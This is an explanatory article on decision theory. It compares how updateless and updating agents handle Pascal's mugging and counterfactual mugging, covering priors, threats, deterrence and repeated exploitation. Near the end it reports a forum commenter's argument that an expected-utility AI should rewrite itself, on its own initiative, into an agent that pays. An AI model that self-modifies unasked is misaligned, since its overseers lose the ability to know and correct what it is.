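# Pascal's mugging and whether updateless decision theory is vulnerable to it

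## Pascal's mugging, counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. A stranger with no weapon or credentials asks for a small sum of money, promising an enormous reward for paying or threatening enormous harm for refusing. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent that weights the value of each outcome by its probability seems bound to pay anyway, because the stranger can name an outcome large enough to make up for its low probability.

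Updateless decision theory (UDT) comes from a different set of puzzles. An agent that follows it chooses a whole plan of action using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and keeps to that plan afterwards. UDT is best known for its answer to counterfactual mugging, in which a truthful mugger asks for $100 because of how a coin fell. People often sum up that answer as "UDT pays the mugger". It is harder to say whether an agent that follows UDT also pays the stranger in Pascal's mugging, and the answer depends a good deal on the agent's initial probabilities.

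### Expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much an agent values it. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a one in ten chance of winning $50, and each dollar counts for one unit of utility. A buyer ends up $48 ahead with probability 0.1 and $2 behind with probability 0.9, so buying has an expected utility of 0.1 × 48 − 0.9 × 2 = 3. Not buying has an expected utility of 0, so an agent who maximises expected utility buys the ticket.

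The same agent would be equally keen on a $2 ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of $5,000, or a one in a trillion chance of $5 trillion. All three tickets have an expected net gain of $3, because the prize grows in proportion as the probability shrinks. Real people do not value money this way (a second trillion dollars would add little to the first), but an agent might value something else without limit, such as lives saved or days of happiness. Pascal's mugging is a problem for such agents.

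### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. The observable universe doesn't contain enough atoms to write that number out in digits. The threat uses four arrows, which repeat the three-arrow operation. A few symbols are still enough to name the number, and a short program could compute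 it given unlimited time and memory.

Yudkowsky grants that the threat is extremely improbable. For it to be true, our world would have to be a simulation, the world outside would have to be able to run computations of any finite size, and the stranger would have to be in touch with someone there. A sensible agent gives such a complicated story a very low probability. But suppose that probability is a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3, so the five dollars make no practical difference to the calculation.

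Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would actually do this multiplication. A person would dismiss the stranger as ridiculous, but a program built to calculate expected utilities has no separate sense of absurdity. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

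*Pascal's mugging*, a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to give him ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal declines, but admits to a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger keeps promises. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal reasonably answers that his chance of seeing 20,000 livres is much lower than his chance of seeing 100, because the mugger probably does not have 20,000 livres.

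The mugger then changes what he offers and asks for Pascal's probabilities before naming an amount. He claims to have magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal puts the probability of this at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that the mugger has the powers and will also keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which the dialogue counts as 1 util, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected return of 100 utils. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

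Pascal may have gone wrong by fixing a probability before hearing the amount. If the chance of delivery fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be worth paying for, and nothing in the dialogue rules this out. In Yudkowsky's version, the probability cannot fall that fast, at least for agents who judge a story's probability by how long it takes to describe. Adding one more up-arrow to the promised number makes the description slightly longer and the story slightly less probable, but it increases the stakes by a far larger factor.

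Both versions take their name from Pascal's wager, the argument that one should live as a believer because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so a critic can say that a god who rewards belief, a rival god and a god who admits only atheists to heaven cancel out. This reply doesn't work with finite stakes, because doubling the probability then doubles the expected value, and two opposed possibilities cancel only if their probabilities multiplied by their payoffs match exactly. Yudkowsky points out that even the tiniest imbalance, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, decides what the agent does. Bostrom likewise has his mugger insist that his powers are "strictly finite", so Pascal's doubts about infinity are irrelevant.

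### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega, which predicts people's decisions reliably and never lies. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, so it is asking you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. The question is whether to pay. Unlike Pascal's mugging, this problem involves no magic and no enormous numbers.

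Nesov set up the problem to exclude other reasons for paying. You heard nothing about the game before the toss, so you could not have signed a contract to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so paying earns you no reputation. In a postscript, he asks the reader to assume that the coin was deterministic, so that there is no parallel branch of reality in which another version of you gets $10,000. In the real world, your decision affects only whether you keep your $100.

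A commenter on Nesov's post noted that Joshua Von Korff had already come up with much the same problem, in work that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. According to the entry on the problem at LessWrong, the discussion site where Nesov posted, people generally agree that an agent who can commit itself before the toss should do so. They disagree about what an agent should do if it made no commitment and already knows that the coin landed tails.

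### Updateless decision theory

The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Wei Dai's proposal, on the same site, to 13 August. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) did not yet use the name "updateless", but its first worked example was counterfactual mugging, with heads and tails swapped.

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input, which contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output, which is what the agent does. A possible world is a program that calls this algorithm one or more times. It may also contain a predictor that works out what the algorithm would return for an input that never comes up in that world. By choosing an output, the algorithm determines how all of these programs run.

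A little notation makes this exact. A policy, written π, is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The prior P(w) is the weight the agent gives to world w before it has observed anything, and U(w, π) is the utility of the way things go in w if the agent's policy is π. UDT selects the policy with the highest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π), summed over all worlds w,

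and the agent then does whatever that policy assigns to the observation it has in fact made.

An updating agent works in a different order. It makes its observation o first, drops every world in which it would not have observed o, and scales up the weights of the remaining worlds until they add to 1. That is what conditioning, or updating, means, and it gives new probabilities P(w | o). Then it picks the act a with the highest value of

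EU(a) = Σ P(w | o) · U(w, a).

Causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard theories in philosophy, both have an agent update on what it has observed before it chooses. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for.

For most decisions the change of order makes no difference. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored for accuracy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A UDT agent looks for the mapping from histories of draws to predictions that has the highest average score over every possible order of the balls. The best mapping is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn: 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red, 3/8 after two reds,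 and 3/7 after two reds and a white. An updating agent would give the same probabilities. The UDT agent still counts the orders that the draws have ruled out, but its prediction after "red, red, white" does not change its score in those orders, so they do not affect which prediction is best.

Updating before choosing an action and choosing a policy before updating can give different answers when something in the world responds to the agent's policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that has become rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher who can read its source code and predict it perfectly has written a computer virus that will cost them both at least $150 million, unless the AI wires the researcher $100 million within a day of the virus's release. The researcher will release the virus only if the AI is going to pay. An AI that updates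 finds the virus already released and pays $100 million to avoid the larger loss, and the researcher released the virus because the AI would do this. A UDT agent compares policies instead. A policy of paying if threatened loses $100 million in every world that contains this researcher, while a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher then doesn't release the virus.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that an agent must both choose a policy and stop conditioning on its observations if it is to act as it would have committed itself to act. The AI that has already updated on the virus's release has dropped every world in which the researcher held back. Those are the worlds in which a policy of refusing does better, so the AI gains nothing by choosing a policy after updating.

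In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent chose one output at a time, for the input it actually received. Dai soon found a fault in this, which LessWrong's entry on UDT illustrates with a coin toss. Someone shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other face. An agent that evaluates single outputs has to guess what it would do in the other case, and if it expects to choose $10 there, it chooses $10 here too. Under UDT 1.1, the repaired version used in the formula above, the agent evaluates whole policies and chooses $20 in both cases, which is the best policy.

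McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. The short formula doesn't show that the agent has to know how each world would run if its policy were π, which it can seldom work out in full. McAllister's statement therefore includes a function that gives the probability of each set of world histories for each policy. Dai had called this the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left open how it should work. The arguments about the two muggings don't depend on the details, because the consequences of paying and of refusing are clear enough in both.

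### Where the prior comes from

UDT needs a prior but does not supply one. In discussions of thought experiments, people nearly always take the prior from the story. Abram Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that even this takes some work. Nesov's story says that the coin landed tails, and a prior that already contained this fact would leave no heads world to care about. So the theorist leaves out the result and builds a prior with two worlds, heads and tails, at 50 per cent each. This is a specified prior, and it omits everything the story does not mention.

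An agent in an unfamiliar world needs a prior that gives some weight to every world it might be in. The usual candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Each computable world can be described by a program, written as a string of bits (zeros and ones), and a program k bits long contributes a weight of 2 to the power of minus k. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, while a 30-bit program gets about one in a billion. The 1 in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal grants the mugger is the weight of a program of about 53 bits, which is less than seven characters of ordinary computer text. A program that described a whole world with a magical mugger in it would surely be much longer.

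In practice the agent sees only a string of data x, and many different programs may produce it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out the standard formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits and the sum runs over every program whose output begins with x. A technical condition on the programs keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Shorter programs count for more, so the formula is a precise version of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. No computer can evaluate M exactly, though a program can approximate it better and better. Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the best-known agent built on this prior, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, as a foil in *Embedded Agency* (2019): AIXI weighs every computable environment, but is itself uncomputable and so could not exist inside any of the environments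 it considers.

The weights are also partly arbitrary. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or strictly on the universal machine that runs it, and there are infinitely many such machines. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that on some choices of machine, an agent that has seen a long run of zeros need not expect another zero. Defenders reply that all of these priors converge on the same predictions as the data come in. Convergence helps an updating agent more than a UDT agent, because it concerns probabilities after conditioning. If a UDT agent's choice has effects in worlds that the data have ruled out, those worlds still count at their original weights, which depend on the machine.

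The universal prior weights a program only by its length, regardless of how long it runs or how much memory it uses. A short program can therefore describe a world with 3↑↑↑↑3 people. This makes Yudkowsky's mugging possible and raises the question of whether expected utility has a definite value under such a prior. Dai's founding post contains both ways of choosing the weights. His examples use small programs with specified priors, but he suggests that a general decision theory should by default range over all mathematical structures, which include more than the computable worlds.

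### The two muggings compared

| | Pascal's mugging | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5, or a wallet | $100 |
| Chance of the payoff | Minute; 1 in 10 quadrillion in Bostrom's dialogue | 1 in 2, as judged before the toss |
| Size of the payoff | 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives; the mugger can always name more | $10,000 |
| Where the payoff lies | In the agent's own world, if the mugger's story is true | In the heads world, which the agent knows it is not in |
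| Is the mugger trustworthy? | The agent has every reason to doubt it | Yes, because the problem says so |

Pascal's mugging is hard entirely because it pairs a tiny probability with an enormous utility, and this difficulty arises whether or not the agent updates. If the mugger offered 50 happy days at one chance in ten, nobody would find the case puzzling or need a new decision theory to deal with it. Counterfactual mugging is an unusually favorable bet with an ordinary probability and an ordinary prize. It is hard because the agent learns the result of the coin flip before it has to pay. An agent that conditions on tails gives the heads world a probability of zero, so no prize in that world, however large, can make paying worthwhile.

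Trust also affects which possibilities an agent has to consider. Omega is honest by stipulation, so a theorist can model counterfactual mugging with just two worlds. Pascal's mugger might be lying, so an agent that takes the offer seriously has to ask what else might be true if the mugger's story might be, including whether the mugger would keep the promise and whether some other being would do the opposite. A prior that contains only the mugger's story leaves out these alternatives, which is one reason the choice between a specified and a universal prior matters so much more in Pascal's mugging.

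Counterfactual mugging becomes much more like Pascal's mugging once the agent may doubt Omega and the prize is large enough to outweigh that doubt. Commenters under Nesov's post soon raised the stakes. In one variant, Omega would have revealed the secrets of safe artificial intelligence on heads, and on tails asks you to murder 15 people. In another, it would have filled ten times the observable universe with good things on heads, and on tails asks you to blow up this one. One reply was that anyone who seems to be facing such a choice has more likely gone insane than met Omega. This breaks the rules of the thought experiment, but it is reasonable, and it shows how much the original problem depends on the stipulation that Omega is honest.

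When people write that "UDT pays the mugger", or that UDT "gets mugged", they nearly always mean Nesov's problem, with a specified prior of one half on each side of the coin. According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, UDT prescribes handing over the $100 because the decision influences the heads branch as well as the tails branch. Whether a UDT agent pays Omega is a separate question from whether it pays Pascal's mugger, and a yes to one does not settle the other. A reader who has just met Yudkowsky's stranger can easily miss this and take the phrase as an admission of gullibility. An agent that updates can pay Pascal's mugger and still refuse Omega. Bostrom's Pascal forms his probabilities from what he has seen and heard in the alley and loses his wallet, but he would keep his $100 if Omega told him the coin had landed tails.

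## What an updateless agent does when a Pascal's mugger appears

In the simplest model of the encounter, a UDT agent pays Yudkowsky's stranger in exactly the cases where an updating agent pays. This holds even though the UDT agent chose its policy before it met anyone, using a prior that gives honest muggers with magic powers very little probability. The two agents behave differently only when muggers react to the agent's policy, and even then the UDT agent pays if the mugger's claim is large enough.

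### The argument with a small prior

Let m be the event that the agent hears the mugger's claim and T the event that the claim is true. Paying costs c, and an honest mugger delivers a payoff worth V. Specifying a prior for this problem requires only three kinds of world: nobody makes the claim, someone makes it falsely, or someone makes it truthfully. The argument that a UDT agent pays has five premises.

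1. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility by its prior.
2. The prior gives some weight, however small, to worlds with an honest mugger.
3. The agent's response to the claim makes a difference only in worlds where it hears the claim.
4. The agent's policy has no effect on whether a mugger appears or on whether the mugger is honest.
5. The mugger can name a payoff large enough to make up for the small weight.

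Compare two policies that differ only in how the agent responds to m. In worlds where nobody makes the claim, both policies lead to the same events, so those worlds add the same amount to both totals and cancel. In worlds with a lying mugger, the payer ends up c behind the refuser. With an honest mugger, the payer ends up V − c ahead. Weighting these differences by the prior and adding them gives

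EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = P(m and T) · V − P(m) · c.

So a UDT agent pays when P(m and T) · V is greater than P(m) · c. An updating agent has heard the claim and uses the conditional probability P(T | m), which is P(m and T) divided by P(m). It pays when P(T | m) · V is greater than c. That is the UDT agent's condition with both sides divided by P(m), so the two agents always make the same choice.

Suppose the agent starts with a one in 10,000 chance of ever hearing such a claim, and thinks that one such claim in 10^20 would be true. The mugger wants $5 and promises 10^30 units of utility, with a dollar counting as one unit. The prior probability of hearing a true claim is then 10^−24, so a policy of paying has an expected gain of 10^−24 × 10^30 = 1,000,000 units and an expected cost of 10^−4 × 5 = 0.0005 units. An agent that updates on hearing the claim compares an expected gain of 10^−20 ×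 10^30 = 10 billion units with a cost of 5. Both of the UDT agent's figures are 10,000 times smaller, so the two agents make the same choice. At these odds, either agent pays for any promise above 5 × 10^20 units.

An updateless agent discounts both the payoff and the $5 price by P(m), the probability of meeting the mugger. Those who expect it to refuse mistakenly discount only the payoff. An honest mugger was less likely before the meeting (10^−24) than after it (10^−20), but the loss of $5 was less likely by the same factor. The agent's decision would therefore be the same even if P(m) were 10^−40.

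A UDT agent can respond to evidence without changing its probabilities, as with the urn of balls in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Suppose a room has a red button and a green button. With 75 per cent probability, a truthful sign offers $5 for pressing red, and otherwise it offers $5 for pressing green. Always pressing red yields $3.75 on average, and always pressing green yields $1.25. Following the sign yields $5 every time, so it is the best policy. A UDT agent therefore presses green when it sees the green sign, even though it still gives the red-sign worlds three times the weight. Its response to the green sign changes nothing in the red-sign worlds, so their weight doesn't affect the choice. For the same reason, worlds without a mugger don't affect how the agent responds to one, provided that nobody in those worlds is predicting what it would do if it met one.

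A UDT agent could work out its response before it met the mugger. In McAllister's version of the theory, the agent calculates the best policy once, without using any observations, and afterwards only looks up its answer. So if the agent pays the mugger, it does so because paying was part of the best policy under its original prior.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, gets the same result without mentioning UDT. A friend, Arnauld, warns Pascal that a gang of muggers preys on people like him, and urges him to plan ahead. Pascal agrees to choose a plan using his present probabilities and to stick to it even if he later changes his mind, which makes it a policy in the UDT sense. He then considers each way a mugger might look and sound. His best plan is to hand over the wallet in every case where the probability he now assigns to the mugger being honest,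 multiplied by the promised days of happiness, exceeds the one day his wallet is worth.

Planning ahead does have one advantage, because Pascal can allow for mistakes he expects to make. In Russell's simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal guesses at random which kind he has met. The mugger asks for his guess and offers a deal that, if the guess is right, is 50 per cent better than fair. When Pascal plans, he puts the chance of honesty at the average, about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he will later guess. If he guesses high, the offer is worth about three-quarters of a day, and he should plan to refuse it. If he guesses low, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times more, and the offer is worth over 7,500 days.

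Pascal's best plan is therefore to turn down the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less so, which he admits is bizarre. The plan doesn't protect him from Bostrom's mugger either, because allowing for error roughly halves the value of a high guess, and that mugger's offer looked 100 times better than the wallet. Larger errors may call for a larger discount, but Russell's Arnauld concedes that any discount is finite, so some offers will still look worth accepting.

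### What "vulnerable" means

An agent that pays one mugger may just have taken a bet that was good by its own probabilities, so the payment doesn't by itself show that the agent has a problem. The problem is that the mugger can get any price by naming large enough stakes.

Bradley Monton, whom Russell quotes, argues that for any non-zero probability Pascal gives to the promise, some promised utility would be enough to make him hand over the money. Monton holds the probability fixed as the promise grows, as Bostrom's Pascal did. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, reports Peter Baumann's suggestion that Pascal's probability should fall as the promise rises. The post rejects this suggestion because the mugger would use the same magic for any amount, so doubt about the magic does not grow with the amount. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a promise to do a card trick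 is far easier to believe than a promise of quadrillions of days.

The same commenter offered a definition that allows for this. Take a series of claims that differ only in a number n, and write m_n for hearing the nth claim, T_n for its being true and V_n for what it promises. An agent is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging if, for every cost c, there is some n for which

P(T_n | m_n) · V_n > c.

The commenter also wrote this as a limit, with the product going to infinity as n does. This is slightly stricter than the definition needs, because the mugger can choose which number to say. The product could rise and fall forever, as long as its peaks grew without bound.

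Suppose an agent always assigns probability 10/n to a mugger's promise of $n. The expected payoff is then $10 for every n, so the agent gives $5 to anyone who asks but would never give $11. It gives up small sums easily, but it is not vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because a larger promise doesn't raise the expected payoff. A mugger who wants more has to offer better evidence.

An agent that halves a story's probability for every extra bit in its description is in a worse position. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calculates how far this penalty goes. If the mugger promises to save a googol lives (10^100), a description of about 332 bits is enough to cancel the promise, and a full account of a being who runs our world as a simulation could well be that long. Cancelling a promise of a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol) would take something like a googol bits, far more than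 any story a person could tell in an alley needs. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Bostrom's figures are too small to show the problem, since one can simply give a stranger's magic a probability below 1 in 10^18. The worked example above has the same limitation, because it shows only that the agent pays at particular numbers, and the agent is vulnerable only if the promised benefit can keep growing faster than its probability falls.

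Another commenter under the LessWrong post proposed an "anti-mugging axiom", which says that, given what an agent knows, a single bound on probability times utility should hold for every event the agent considers. But the mugger changes what the agent knows by speaking. Each m_n is a new state of knowledge with its own bound, and under the axiom these bounds can grow without limit, so an agent is safe only if one bound covers all the claims it might hear.

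If the five premises hold, a UDT agent meets this definition exactly when an updating agent does. For each n, the UDT agent's condition is again the updating agent's condition multiplied through by P(m_n). Protecting a UDT agent from an isolated mugger requires changing its prior or its utility function (for instance, by bounding utility), and the same change would protect an updating agent.

### Repeated exploitation

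One reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objected that if you give a Pascal's mugger $10, anyone can take $10 from you in the same way as often as they like. Another calculated that if each $10 had a one in a quadrillion chance of success, someone who owned all the money in the world would have a 94 per cent chance of going broke before winning anything.

Foreseeing ruin is not enough to make a UDT agent refuse to pay. It chooses a whole policy in advance, so it can see the combined effect of paying many muggers, while an updating agent considers them one at a time. Suppose the agent has $100,000 and expects to meet 20,000 muggers, each asking for $5, promising $10^30 in return, and having a 10^−20 chance of being honest. If it pays them all, it will almost certainly end up with nothing, since its chance of meeting even one honest mugger is at most 2 in 10^16. Yet its expected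 gain is 20,000 × $10 billion, or $2 × 10^14, against a loss of $100,000.

The muggers may not be independent of one another. A further comment under the post points out that magic may be impossible, in which case no number of attempts will help. This dependence makes ruin even more likely but does not change the expected gain. If either all 20,000 muggers are honest or none of them is, the chance of any payoff is only 10^−20, but the payoff is 20,000 times as large as one mugger's.

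A shortage of money makes the agent more selective about whom it pays. With only $5 left, it should wait if a better offer is likely. But a vulnerable agent will usually judge the offer with the bigger number to be better, so being selective doesn't make its choices sensible.

The agent could also ask for proof. A being with the powers the mugger describes could open a portal in the sky, and a policy of paying only after a demonstration would screen out nearly every fraud. But if one honest mugger in a million would decline to give one, along with practically all the frauds, the chance that a mugger who declines is honest is about 10^−26. Multiplying this by 10^30 gives 10,000, which is still more than $5. Asking for proof is worthwhile because it takes little effort, but the agent still ends up paying the mugger who refuses to give any.

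### When muggers respond to the policy

So far we have assumed that the agent's policy doesn't affect who turns up. But real muggers prefer victims who pay. If frauds can learn or guess the agent's policy, the fourth premise is false and the two agents can disagree.

Suppose that a reputation for paying raises the chance of meeting a fraud from one in 10,000 to near certainty, but makes an honest mugger no more likely. The policy of paying now costs $5 instead of $0.0005, and it still gains 10^−24 · V. The promised amount V must therefore exceed 5 × 10^24 for paying to be worthwhile, compared with 5 × 10^20 for an isolated mugger.

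The policy matters for promises between those two figures. If a mugger promises 10^22, for example, a UDT agent compares a gain of 0.01 with a cost of 5 and refuses. An updating agent whose habits the muggers know has no stable answer. If it refuses, frauds stay away, so a mugger who does appear has a 10^−20 chance of being honest. The offer is then worth 100, and the agent wants to pay. But once muggers expect it to pay, more frauds come, the chance of honesty falls to 10^−24, and the offer is worth only 0.01, so the agent wants to refuse again. A UDT agent avoids this cycle because it counts the frauds that each policy would attract.

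The UDT agent still pays when promised 10^30, because the expected gain of 1,000,000 exceeds the cost of 5. The frauds would have to do more damage to make it refuse. Suppose the agent has $100,000 and ten billion frauds line up, with the honest mugger, if there is one, at a random place in the line. The agent can afford to pay 20,000 of them, so it has 2 chances in a million of reaching the honest one. The expected gain from paying falls to 2 while the cost rises to the whole $100,000, so the agent refuses. But if the promise were 10^36 and no less likely to be true, the expected gain would be 2,000,000 and the agent would pay again.

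Frauds can take no more than the agent has, while the promise has no upper limit. However, a bigger promise may be less likely to be made and less likely to be true. Because the loss from a bad reputation no longer shrinks with P(m_n), the mugger now needs P(m_n and T_n) · V_n to grow without limit, which is a slightly stronger condition than the definition of vulnerability requires. A prior based on description length easily allows this, since a short phrase can name an enormous number. The argument also assumes that the $100,000 has no vast use of its own. A richer prior might include beings who reward people for keeping their money, and Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, base their "many muggers" reply on the wider range of muggers an agent might consider.

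### Threats and deterrence

An agent's policy has a stronger effect on threats, because someone who makes threats to get money has no reason to threaten an agent that never gives in. This is why the AI in Soares and Fallenstein's story of the computer virus loses nothing by having a policy of refusing. Yudkowsky's original mugger also makes a threat, and one might hope that the same policy would work on him.

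*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* says that "the problem disappears" if you commit in advance to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. This is right if muggers are certain to stay away from people who refuse, but it fails if there is any chance that a mugger will approach them anyway.

Let H be the harm that the mugger threatens, and suppose that paying always prevents it. As before, an agent that pays has a probability of 10^−4 of hearing a threat and 10^−24 of hearing one that the mugger can and would carry out. Suppose that almost all of these dangerous muggers want only the money and would leave a known refuser alone, but that one in a trillion would make the threat anyway and carry it out. The expected loss is then 10^−4 × 5 = 0.0005 from a policy of paying and 10^−36 · H from a policy of refusing, since only the undeterred muggers would harm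 anyone.

With H at 10^30, the expected loss from refusing is a millionth of a unit, so a UDT agent refuses. An updating agent that takes the mugger's presence as given calculates 10 billion units of expected harm and pays. UDT has the same kind of advantage here as in the virus story. A policy of refusing helps in the worlds where it deters the threat, but does no good on the occasions when someone threatens a known refuser anyway.

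The advantage disappears when H is larger. If H is 10^33, the loss from refusing is 0.001, twice the loss from paying, so the UDT agent pays.

| Case | Expected gain from paying, or harm it prevents | Expected cost of paying | UDT agent pays when the stake exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer from an isolated mugger | 10^−24 · V | 0.0005 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Offer, with one fraud sure to visit a payer | 10^−24 · V | 5 | 5 × 10^24 |
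| Threat, with one dangerous mugger in a trillion undeterred | 10^−36 · H | 0.0005 | 5 × 10^32 |
| Offer, with ten billion frauds queuing to take $100,000 | 2 × 10^−30 · V | 100,000 | 5 × 10^34 |

Deterrence works against threats of every size only if the share of undeterred muggers is exactly zero. A specified prior can make it zero by leaving such muggers out, as the virus story does, but not if the prior gives weight to every computable world, because someone who would make the threat anyway is easy to describe. The mugger might enjoy cruelty or have misread the agent. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's mugger makes an offer to get a video for a decision theory conference, and a person with that motive would be just as happy to film a refusal.

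The LessWrong post itself points out a second difficulty with the proposal. A policy of ignoring threats and accepting good trades does not protect Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who threatens nobody. If the mugger is honest, he gives up some magic in exchange for Pascal's wallet, and Pascal comes out far ahead. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky also rewrote the original mugging as an offer, in which the stranger asks for five dollars to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people in his simulations from dying. Turning down offers discourages frauds, but it does nothing to prevent harm, and it forfeits the payoff if the mugger is honest.

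It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky's second version is an offer or a threat. It is a threat if the stranger would otherwise have let those people live and endangers them only to get the five dollars. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* explains why this is hard to settle. Identifying a threat requires a "default", meaning what would have happened without the bargaining, and the payoffs alone do not reveal it. Without a default, someone who refrains from blowing up your car seems to be giving you a gift. A natural test is to ask what the other party would do if it thought the agent could not respond to incentives. By this test, someone who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child is blackmailing you if they would have rescued the child anyway, but selling a service if they don't care about the child. A policy based on this test rewards people for becoming callous, because their threats then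 count as offers. It also requires the agent to know what a being from outside its universe would have done for free.

Some cases have no mugger. Yudkowsky regrets not making clear in 2007 that the problem was "general to situations beyond the Mugger". In his later example, a physicist's equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, which would give small decisions on Earth now enormous stakes. Russell's Arnauld imagines donors choosing between nets that ward off deadly fevers and magical machines that would help far more people if they worked. A donor may have good reasons to prefer the nets, but deterrence is not one of them, because the donor's policy does not affect whether the machines work.

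## Why updateless decision theory pays the counterfactual mugger when the prior is given

A UDT agent whose prior gives heads and tails equal weight pays Omega. The standard calculation comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 if the coin lands tails and receives $10,000 if it lands heads, so the policy is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing is worth $0, so paying wins.

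A UDT agent would still pay at much worse odds. If heads has probability q, a policy of paying has an expected value of 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive whenever q is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. If the coin lands heads only once in a thousand tosses, the policy loses about $90 on average, so a UDT agent refuses to pay.

### Why an updating agent refuses

An updating agent does the same sum after learning that the coin landed tails, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

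The two agents always agreed about an isolated Pascal's mugger. They disagree here because the request and the reward occur in different worlds. An honest Pascal's mugger delivers the reward in a world where the agent has heard the claim, so an agent that conditions on the claim still counts both what it hands over and the reward. Omega gives the reward only in the heads world, where it never asks for the $100, so an agent that conditions on the request counts the loss of $100 but not the reward. The argument about Pascal's mugger assumed that the agent's response matters only in worlds where it hears the claim. That assumption fails here because the reward in the heads world depends on Omega's prediction of how the agent would respond to the request.

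Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to choose by policy. An agent that selects policies can always behave like an updating agent, because "do whatever an updating agent would do" is itself a policy, but the reverse isn't always possible. So UDT never does worse than updating when success is measured by the prior. The dispute over Omega is about whether the prior is still the right measure once the coin has landed.

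### The case for paying

Before the toss, anyone who knew about the game would want to commit to paying. A commenter on Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that an AI that maximises expected utility should therefore rewrite itself today, if it can, into an agent that will pay tomorrow. An AI that updates would then not stay that way for long, and the commenter considers it a waste of time to study theories that an AI would abandon.

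A commenter under Nesov's post argues from the case where the coin lands heads. Suppose Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. The commenter argues that you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person requires paying when the coin lands tails.

Both arguments appeal to someone for whom the toss could still go either way, or went the other way. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) points out that an agent "born into" the problem, meeting Omega before it has had a chance to commit, gets no reason to pay from commitment. Timing can matter even for an agent that did commit. If Omega made its prediction first, an agent that committed on causal grounds would not pay, because its commitment could not have caused the prediction, but one that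 committed on evidential grounds still could, because committing was evidence of what Omega had predicted.

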